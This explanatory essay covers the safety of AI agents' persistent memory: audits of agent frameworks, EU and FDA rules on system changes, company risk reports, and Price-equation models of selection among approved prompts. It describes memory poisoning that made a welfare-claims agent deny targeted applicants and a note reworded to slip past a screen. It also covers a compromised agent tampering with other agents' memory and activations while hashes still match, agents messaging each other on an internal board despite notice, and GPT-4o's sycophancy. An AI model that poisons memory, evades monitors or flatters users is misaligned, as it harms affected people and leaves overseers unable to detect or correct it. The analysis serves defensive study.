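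The ledger does not check what a note contains. If an agent writes the line about skipping the billing tests during normal work, the new memory is a legitimate successor to the old one. The same is true if the text comes from an attacker, through a web page the agent reads. ElephantAgent let such an instruction into the memory and then recovered by restoring the last clean version, which someone first has to identify.

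A ledger like this could still help an inspector check a wipe. The SHA-256 hash of an empty file is the same on every computer. If the ledger recorded a separate hash for the memory file, the inspector could confirm that the file was empty on Friday and see when it next changed, without reading the company's notes. Jin, Zhang and colleagues did not test this use, and the check would cover only the files the ledger tracks.

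*From Models to Services* (2026), a survey of security for AI services, reviews methods that let outsiders verify how a provider runs its model. All but one need the provider's help. TOPLOC, for example, has the provider commit to compact fingerprints of the model's internal activations, which can reveal a change to the model or the prompt. A customer can use the remaining method alone, by sending the same prompts repeatedly and comparing the answers statistically with those of a known copy of the model. With about ten samples per prompt, this method had a median detection rate of 77% across the kinds of alteration tested.

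That test requires the original weights. Customers of a closed model can only compare its current answers with earlier ones. Claude Code's users could have detected a change this way in spring 2026, but they could not have identified which part had changed.

### What agent frameworks provide

Many developers build agents with ready-made frameworks, so a rule on memory is easier to enforce if the frameworks already support it. *The Containment Gap* (Hossain, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) audited LangChain Agents, AutoGPT and the OpenAI Agents SDK for six protections, such as a check between an agent's plan and its actions. None of the frameworks had any of the six on by default, though LangChain offered four as options and the OpenAI SDK offered five.

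None of the three offered *memory integrity*, a test that every new entry must pass before the agent stores it, even as an option. LangChain and AutoGPT stored entries without checking them, while the OpenAI kit had no memory layer of its own. The kit's failure is safer because its agents have no memory by default, but a developer who adds memory has to build the protection too.

Hossain and colleagues then tested the effects of the gap on a simulated LangChain agent that decides welfare claims. After ten claims, they planted a false policy note with an instruction to deny low-income applicants from one region. From then on, the agent denied every eligible applicant the note targeted, with each of the three models they tried. A simple program that screened new entries for suspicious patterns stopped the attack and took a small fraction of a millisecond. The researchers concede that someone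 could get past it by wording the note differently.

An audit that checks an agent's results instead of its memory can miss damage. In a follow-up test with more complicated eligibility rules, the planted note lowered GPT-4o-mini's overall accuracy only from 92.5% to 90%, but wrongful denials in the targeted region rose from 25% to 87.5%. An auditor who tracked only accuracy would probably have seen nothing unusual. The test used just 80 claims per condition and the note was planted, so the result shows that such damage can be hard to detect but not how often it happens.

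Products designed to defend agents have had the same gap. *Clawed and Dangerous* (2026) compared twelve of them and found that eleven controlled tool use, but none explicitly protected persistent state. ElephantAgent came out a few months later.

An inspector should also be wary of an agent's own records. In *Ring-0 by Default*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared coding agents with operating systems, which do many of the same jobs. Of 116 standard operating-system mechanisms, 65 had no counterpart in the agents. Most of these were protections, including audit records that the audited program cannot change. Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI all reloaded saved sessions without verifying that they were genuine. A transcript from such an agent can help an inspector reconstruct events, but evidence of compliance has to come from a log that the agent cannot edit.

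### What the EU and US rules cover

The European Union's AI Act comes closest to a legal freeze policy. Before selling a *high-risk* AI system, such as one that screens job applicants, the provider must put it through a *conformity assessment*, a check against the Act's requirements. The provider must repeat the assessment after a *substantial modification*, which is a later change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the original assessment and that either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the system's intended purpose.

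For systems that continue to learn after release, the Act does not count a change as a substantial modification if the provider had already determined it at the first assessment and described it in the technical documentation. Providers must also limit feedback loops in these systems, in which biased outputs become the input for later decisions. An agent that saves notes about its own decisions and reads them back could create such a loop.

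These duties do not apply yet. An amendment that took effect on July 27, 2026 moved the start date for stand-alone high-risk systems from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027, as National Law Review reports. For AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices and machinery, the duties start on August 2, 2028, according to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now* (2026). National market surveillance authorities gained their enforcement powers in August 2026, but in practice a country cannot enforce the rules until it has set up its authority.

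The rule on modifications covers the whole AI system, not just the model, so in principle it can apply to prompts, settings and memory. How far it extends is unsettled. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from the Brussels research centre CERRE with input from members including Apple and Microsoft, uses the example of a retailer's tool for screening job applications. In one version, the personnel department uses the vendor's controls to change the scoring weights and lower the cut-off for the shortlist. The code and training data stay the same, but the risks may change. CERRE asks whether this is a substantial modification, and in June 2026 the EU's AI Office was still preparing guidelines.

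Memory makes it harder to decide whether a change requires a new assessment. The screening agent might note that a manager rejected three applicants with career breaks, and then rank similar people lower. The effect resembles a change to the scoring weights, but no person made it. Whether it requires a new assessment would depend partly on what the vendor described in the first one. CERRE observes that vendors can choose strategically how broadly to draw the first assessment, because a broader one leaves fewer later changes that require another.

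The rule fits general-purpose agents worst, because they usually have no initial conformity assessment and so no approved baseline to compare a later version with. An office assistant might also begin ranking job candidates even though no one deployed it for that. According to CERRE, the provision that makes a company responsible when it turns a general system into a high-risk one suits deliberate choices better than uses that emerge from an agent's own behaviour. The billing agent would probably fall outside the high-risk rules however much it drifted.

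In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) applies a similar idea to medical devices. Since Congress changed the law in December 2022, manufacturers have been able to ask the FDA to authorise a *predetermined change control plan*. Under the agency's final guidance for AI-enabled software, from December 2024, the plan should include a description of the planned changes, a protocol for developing and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. Once the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission, but a significant change outside the plan generally needs one.

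The FDA wrote this guidance mainly for retrained models, but a plan covers changes to the device's software, so a manufacturer could presumably include a revised system prompt. An agent's memory fits less well, because the manufacturer has to specify each change closely enough to test it, and nobody can list the agent's notes before it writes them. The guidance would otherwise suit such notes, since it allows automatic changes and changes that differ from one hospital to another.

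Under either set of rules, a provider could more easily commit to limits on a system's memory than to what the memory will contain. It could declare that notes have fixed fields and expire after 28 days, and that the system must pass its tests with its memory both full and empty. A regulator could then treat any departure from those limits as a change that needs approval.

### What AI companies report about their own agents

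AI companies use their most capable models internally, often before the public can, and outsiders know little about how agents running on those models store and share information. The main public evidence comes from *risk reports*, in which a company assesses how its models could cause severe harm and how well its safeguards work.

In a May 2026 post, *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment*, Redwood Research argues that risk reports rely too heavily on tests before release. These tests can miss the spread of harmful aims between instances, which Redwood described in 2025. A model could pass without deceiving its testers, because it might not have a harmful aim when they tested it. Redwood considers such spread the most plausible near-term route to an AI that consistently works against its developer, though still quite unlikely with the models of the time.

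Redwood's example is Grok, which often called itself "MechaHitler" on X for a period in 2025. Redwood believes the persona spread partly through public posts, but xAI blamed outdated instructions in its software, so it is unclear how much of the behaviour spread that way.

Redwood also describes an attack that memory wipes and signed prompt files would not block. An agent that broke into its developer's systems could alter other agents' memory files and prompts, or tamper with the servers that run the model. For instance, it could steer the model's behaviour by adding numbers to its internal activations, and the approved prompt would still have the right hash. Attestation of the server's software could expose some of this tampering, which is a reason for a company to use it internally as well as for customers.

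Redwood found no discussion of spread during deployment in model reports from Google DeepMind, xAI, OpenAI or Meta. It did find one in Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), the April report on Claude Mythos Preview, and largely agreed with its analysis. Anthropic had already covered the subject in its February *Risk Report* (2026), in a section of about a page under the same title.

In the April report, Anthropic argues that an agent would struggle to spread a complex plan, or a text that triggers misbehaviour, to many other instances unnoticed. The agent could, for example, push code, send internal messages or ask employees to post things online, but automated monitors or employees read the text sent through these channels. Anthropic expects that somebody would probably come across a large piece of such information if it reached hundreds of instances over a few days. It also mentions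 compaction as a possible route.

The section does not mention persistent memory. Anthropic could extend the argument to notes, which are also text, but it would be weaker there because it concerns large pieces of information. Herd's example of a belief that could redirect an agent's values fits in one sentence. The auditing model that Das and colleagues tested read every note and still stopped only about half of the harmful goals.

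The events at OpenAI that summer, three months after the report, support one part of Anthropic's reasoning and undermine another. People came across the agents' message board, as Anthropic would have predicted. But the agents were still using it in July, even though a team had seen some of it in late May. Noticing a message limits the spread only if whoever notices it understands it and can stop the agents involved.

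Anthropic also acknowledges a gap in its assessment, which drew on real internal use of the model. It considers the main remaining risk of undetected bad tendencies to be a change in that use, such as heavy reliance on a scaffold that nobody has used before. A company could allow only limited use of a new scaffold until an assessment has covered it.

Redwood mainly criticises Anthropic for analysing the spread of misalignment in one section and then leaving it out of its overall conclusions. It recommends listing such spread as a separate route to harm, and assessing whether a model's motivations stay stable throughout deployment. It also expects one of Anthropic's main reassurances to stop holding soon, because that reassurance depends on Mythos Preview being poor at carrying out long plans in secret. To assess stability, a company would have to repeat its tests on agents that have real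 accumulated notes, and publish how long those notes last and which instances can read them.

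## Does selection continue when every agent runs an approved version?

Suppose the billing company also sells a support assistant with three approved versions of its prompt. The company checks every signature and wipes every agent's notes on Friday, so no single agent drifts. But if customers use one version more and more, the behaviour the average customer sees still changes, through a process biologists call selection.

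### The conditions for selection

The biologist Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, reduced Darwin's argument to three principles:

- Variation: the individuals in a population differ from one another.
- Differences in success: some kinds survive and reproduce at higher rates than others, because of how they differ.
- Inheritance: offspring tend to share their parents' success or failure.

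While all three conditions hold, the population will change. Lewontin did not require any particular mechanism of inheritance and counted cultural inheritance, so copied text can count too. Selection doesn't require scarcity either. If two strains of bacteria have more food than they can use, the one that divides faster still becomes a larger share of the total. *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection* (2026) calls these conditions a generally accepted summary, although some theorists dispute how general they are.

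Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that competition will make AI systems meet all three conditions for natural selection. Developers adapt agents to many different tasks, which creates variation. They build new agents by modifying or imitating earlier ones, which is enough for inheritance even if no agent copies itself. Firms also keep and copy the designs that do well. Useful agents will spread, but so may agents that only appear useful, or that are awkward to switch off because a business depends on them. Hendrycks concludes that the most influential agents will probably be selfish, meaning that they spread at people's expense, whether or not they intend to.

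When a model's weights are frozen, what people and agents copy is text and code. An instance copies a memory entry when it repeats the entry in a summary or a project file. Developers copy prompts from one project to another, and customers copy a scaffold version when they install it. Each measure against drift weakens a different condition:

| Measure | Condition it weakens | What remains |
|---|---|---|
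| Periodic memory wipe | Inheritance within one agent's history | Copies in files, and all prompt and scaffold versions |
| Separate, short-lived instances | Inheritance between agents, by cutting off copying | Text that developers give to every instance |
| Approved set | Variation among prompts and scaffolds | Differences between approved versions, and in how much people use them |
| Review of what agents store | Variation among notes | Harmful notes that reviewers do not recognise |

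Some rules also create selection. An expiry timer that restarts with each use, like GitHub Copilot's, tends to keep the memories agents use most. A reviewer is more likely to approve notes that look harmless. The auditor tested by Das and colleagues, for example, let through more of the goals that were wrong only in context. Their experiment covered only one handover, so it does not show agents adapting to review over time.

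### How the average can change while every prompt stays fixed

The Price equation, named after George Price, separates selection from other causes of change. In the form given by Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, it is

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(w Δz)

Applied to prompts, the symbols have these meanings:

- z is a version's value for some trait, such as its tendency to prolong conversations.
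- z̄ is the average of z over all use, and Δz̄ is the change in that average over one cycle.
- w is the version's fitness, the factor by which its share of use grows. By definition, w averages 1.
- Cov(w, z) is the covariance of w and z. It is positive if versions with more of the trait gain share, and this term measures selection.
- Δz is the change in the trait within one version from one cycle to the next. E is the average over all use, so E(w Δz) measures change during transmission.

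Take three equally common approved prompts. These numbers are illustrative, not measured:

| Prompt | Tendency to prolong conversations (z) | Share of use before | Growth factor (w) | Share of use after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 33.3% | 0.8 | 26.7% |
| B | 0.5 | 33.3% | 1.0 | 33.3% |
| C | 0.8 | 33.3% | 1.2 | 40.0% |

The average tendency starts at 0.50. The selection term is

Cov(w, z) = (0.8 × 0.2 + 1.0 × 0.5 + 1.2 × 0.8) / 3 − 1.0 × 0.50 = 0.04

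None of the prompts change, so Δz is zero for each of them and the transmission term is zero. The average still rises to 0.54 in one cycle, although no agent has drifted.

If agents also keep notes that raise every agent's tendency by 0.02 per cycle, the transmission term is 0.02 and the total change is 0.06. A wipe that removes the notes' effect takes away the 0.02 but leaves the 0.04 from selection.

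If use keeps growing in the same proportions, the average reaches 0.61 after three cycles and 0.75 after ten. It cannot pass 0.8, the highest value in the approved set. This limit is a benefit of approval, since prompts that anyone can edit have none. If reviewers had refused prompt C, the average could not have passed 0.5. But the limit can rise whenever developers submit a new version modelled on the most popular one, and they have many opportunities to do so because official prompts change often.

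Gardner stresses that the equation is an identity, not a prediction. It follows from the definitions of its terms and would still hold if customers preferred short conversations. To forecast the change, the company would need to know what its customers prefer and whether that preference will last.

A limit on average behaviour is therefore a poor safety rule. *Evolutionary AI Control* (Cadotte, 2026) proves that selection can push a population's average rate of unauthorised copying above a certified limit while every agent's own rate stays fixed. In the prompt example, a company with a limit of 0.6 on the average would exceed it in the third cycle without editing any prompt. Repeating the original tests on each prompt would give the same results as before. The company would have to track how much people use each version, or set a separate limit for each one.

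### Who does the selecting

Approval determines which versions may run, but not how many agents run each one. Developers influence that number by choosing a default, customers by choosing a product, and competitors by copying what sells.

On one reading, this puts people in the position of animal breeders. In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development may meet Lewontin's conditions but deny that selfishness follows. Dogs also meet the conditions, yet people have made many of them meek and obedient by killing aggressive animals or preventing them from breeding. The outcome depends on who controls reproduction, and people still decide which AI systems to develop and release. GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by competing in the wild. Similarly, the company could withdraw prompt C because it prolongs conversations, however well it sells. If reviewers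 consistently moved use towards prompts with less of the trait, the selection term would become negative.

This is a strong objection to the step from selection to selfishness. It is less reassuring about the approved versions, because breeders can want the wrong things. Boudry and Friederich point out that people have bred some dogs to fight, and that "domesticated" does not mean safe. They also accept that many markets meet Lewontin's minimal conditions, since consumers' purchases decide which product lines survive.

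On the other reading, selection happens mainly through commercial success. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, two biologists and an AI researcher, distinguish "breeder" scenarios, where people set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, where selection arises without them. In a passage that Boudry quotes in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, they argue that even if firms select for docility, downstream platforms may select for engagement or for evading filters. Boudry replies that this is still breeding, by many people with different tastes, and that this variety makes one selfish type less likely to win everywhere.

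Boudry is probably right that this differs from evolution in the wild, where no one chooses. But the distinction matters little to a customer of the support assistant, because the average rises to 0.54 whether people choose prompt C on purpose or just keep talking to it. Boudry accepts that this kind of selection can cause social harm and compares it to designing cigarettes for maximum appeal.

The two sides also disagree about how much a breeder can see. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, argue that people will have to judge complex systems by their outward behaviour, which limits testing for rare catastrophic failures. Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, concedes that this is probably true and carries some risk, but notes that breeders worked this way for millennia without knowing any genetics. That comparison works for common traits, such as a dog's temper, but less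 well for rare failures, which a few hundred test sessions would probably miss.

### What people have observed so far

In one episode at OpenAI, both customers and the developer did the selecting. On April 25, 2025, the company released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version was noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* recounts that some testers had found it slightly "off" before release, but the company launched it after good results in A/B tests, which compare users' reactions to two versions. OpenAI blamed the behaviour on too much training on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and began to withdraw the update three days after releasing it.

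User approval had thus favoured a harmful trait, and the version with that trait had passed OpenAI's own release process. OpenAI then overruled its users' ratings, as a breeder would. But it changed the model's weights rather than a prompt, and it chose between two versions only once, so the case doesn't show that markets push behaviour in the same direction over repeated cycles.

Researchers have also bred scaffolds deliberately. The Darwin Gödel Machine picks a coding agent from an archive, has a language model write a modified version, and tests the result on programming problems. Agents that score well are more likely to become parents of later versions. Boudry classes this as breeding because people chose the tests. In Tierra, an older experiment, small programs copied themselves and competed for memory and processing time, with no human criteria for which ones survived. Parasites and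 deception evolved, safely contained in a closed system.

Selection among pieces of software has been observed, both with and without human criteria. Hendrycks's larger claim, that commercial competition will make agents steadily more selfish, remains a theoretical argument. Boudry counters that newer models have scored better on alignment tests, but those scores don't cover the prompts and scaffolds that customers later choose for the models.

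Closing that gap would require examining the whole deployment. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, argue that regulators cannot use the distinction between breeders and ecosystems until someone turns it into measurable thresholds. They propose an "evolvability risk assessment" of the system around the model. For the support assistant, assessors could ask which text passes from one version to the next, who decides how widely each version runs, and whether longer conversations earn the company more money.

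### One version for everyone

A regulator could go further and permit only one version. The selection term also equals

Cov(w, z) = β × Var(z)

where Var(z) is the variance of the trait across versions and β is the slope of the straight line that best relates fitness to the trait. With a single version the variance is zero, so selection among versions stops, whatever customers prefer. It stops only where the rule applies and people obey it. The authors of the evolvable-AI paper want something close to this for copying in general. A press release from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, the institute of one of them, calls for human control over the "reproduction" of AI systems that is centralised, absolute and complete.

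A drawback of running one approved version is that every agent has the same flaws. Hendrycks compares variety among AI systems to a farmer planting several kinds of seed so that one disease can't destroy the whole field. Suppose each version has a 1% chance of containing a serious flaw. With one version, there is a 1% chance that every agent is flawed. With ten equally common versions whose flaws are independent, the chance that at least one version is flawed rises to about 10%, but the flaw then usually affects only a tenth of the agents. The expected share of flawed agents is 1% in both cases, but with ten versions it is extremely unlikely that every agent is flawed.

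Real versions would give less protection than this, because their flaws would not be independent. Agents running ten different prompts on the same model still share its weights, and the agents on OpenAI's message boards showed how readily instances of one model reach the same bad idea. Spreading the risk properly would require different models as well as different prompts.

ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time of the sycophantic update, so a single flaw could affect a great many people. OpenAI concedes in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that one default cannot suit all of those users. An advantage of running a single version is that one correction repairs every agent.

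Selection on a trait depends only on how much the versions differ in that trait. As a compromise, reviewers could require every approved prompt to have a tendency between 0.2 and 0.3, while allowing prompts to differ in wording, tools and underlying model. The average tendency could then rise by at most 0.1, and the agents would share fewer flaws. This works only for traits that reviewers have thought to measure.

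### Selection between companies

If prompts A, B and C belong to three companies, and each company permits only its own prompt, no selection takes place inside any of them. The average still rises from 0.50 to 0.54 as customers move between companies.

Gardner shows how to divide the selection term between the two levels:

Cov(w, z) = Cov(W, Z) + E(Cov within each company)

Here W is the average fitness of a company's versions, and Z is the average value of their trait. The first part is selection between companies, and the second is the average selection within them. Either part can be larger.

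They can even work in opposite directions. In another illustrative example, two companies of equal size each divide their use equally between two approved prompts:

| Company | Prompt's tendency (z) | Growth factor (w) |
|---|---|---|
| Careful | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Careful | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| Engaging | 0.6 | 1.3 |
| Engaging | 0.8 | 1.1 |

Both companies favour the prompt that prolongs conversations less, which lowers the overall average by 0.01. But customers move from the first company to the second, which raises it by 0.04. The overall average therefore rises from 0.50 to 0.53, even though each company's own average has fallen.

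An auditor at either company would find its agents improving. The rise in the average appears only in figures for the whole market, which the companies may not have. If a regulator instead capped the tendency of every prompt at 0.5, the second company would have to replace both of its prompts, and customers who moved there could no longer push the average above the cap.
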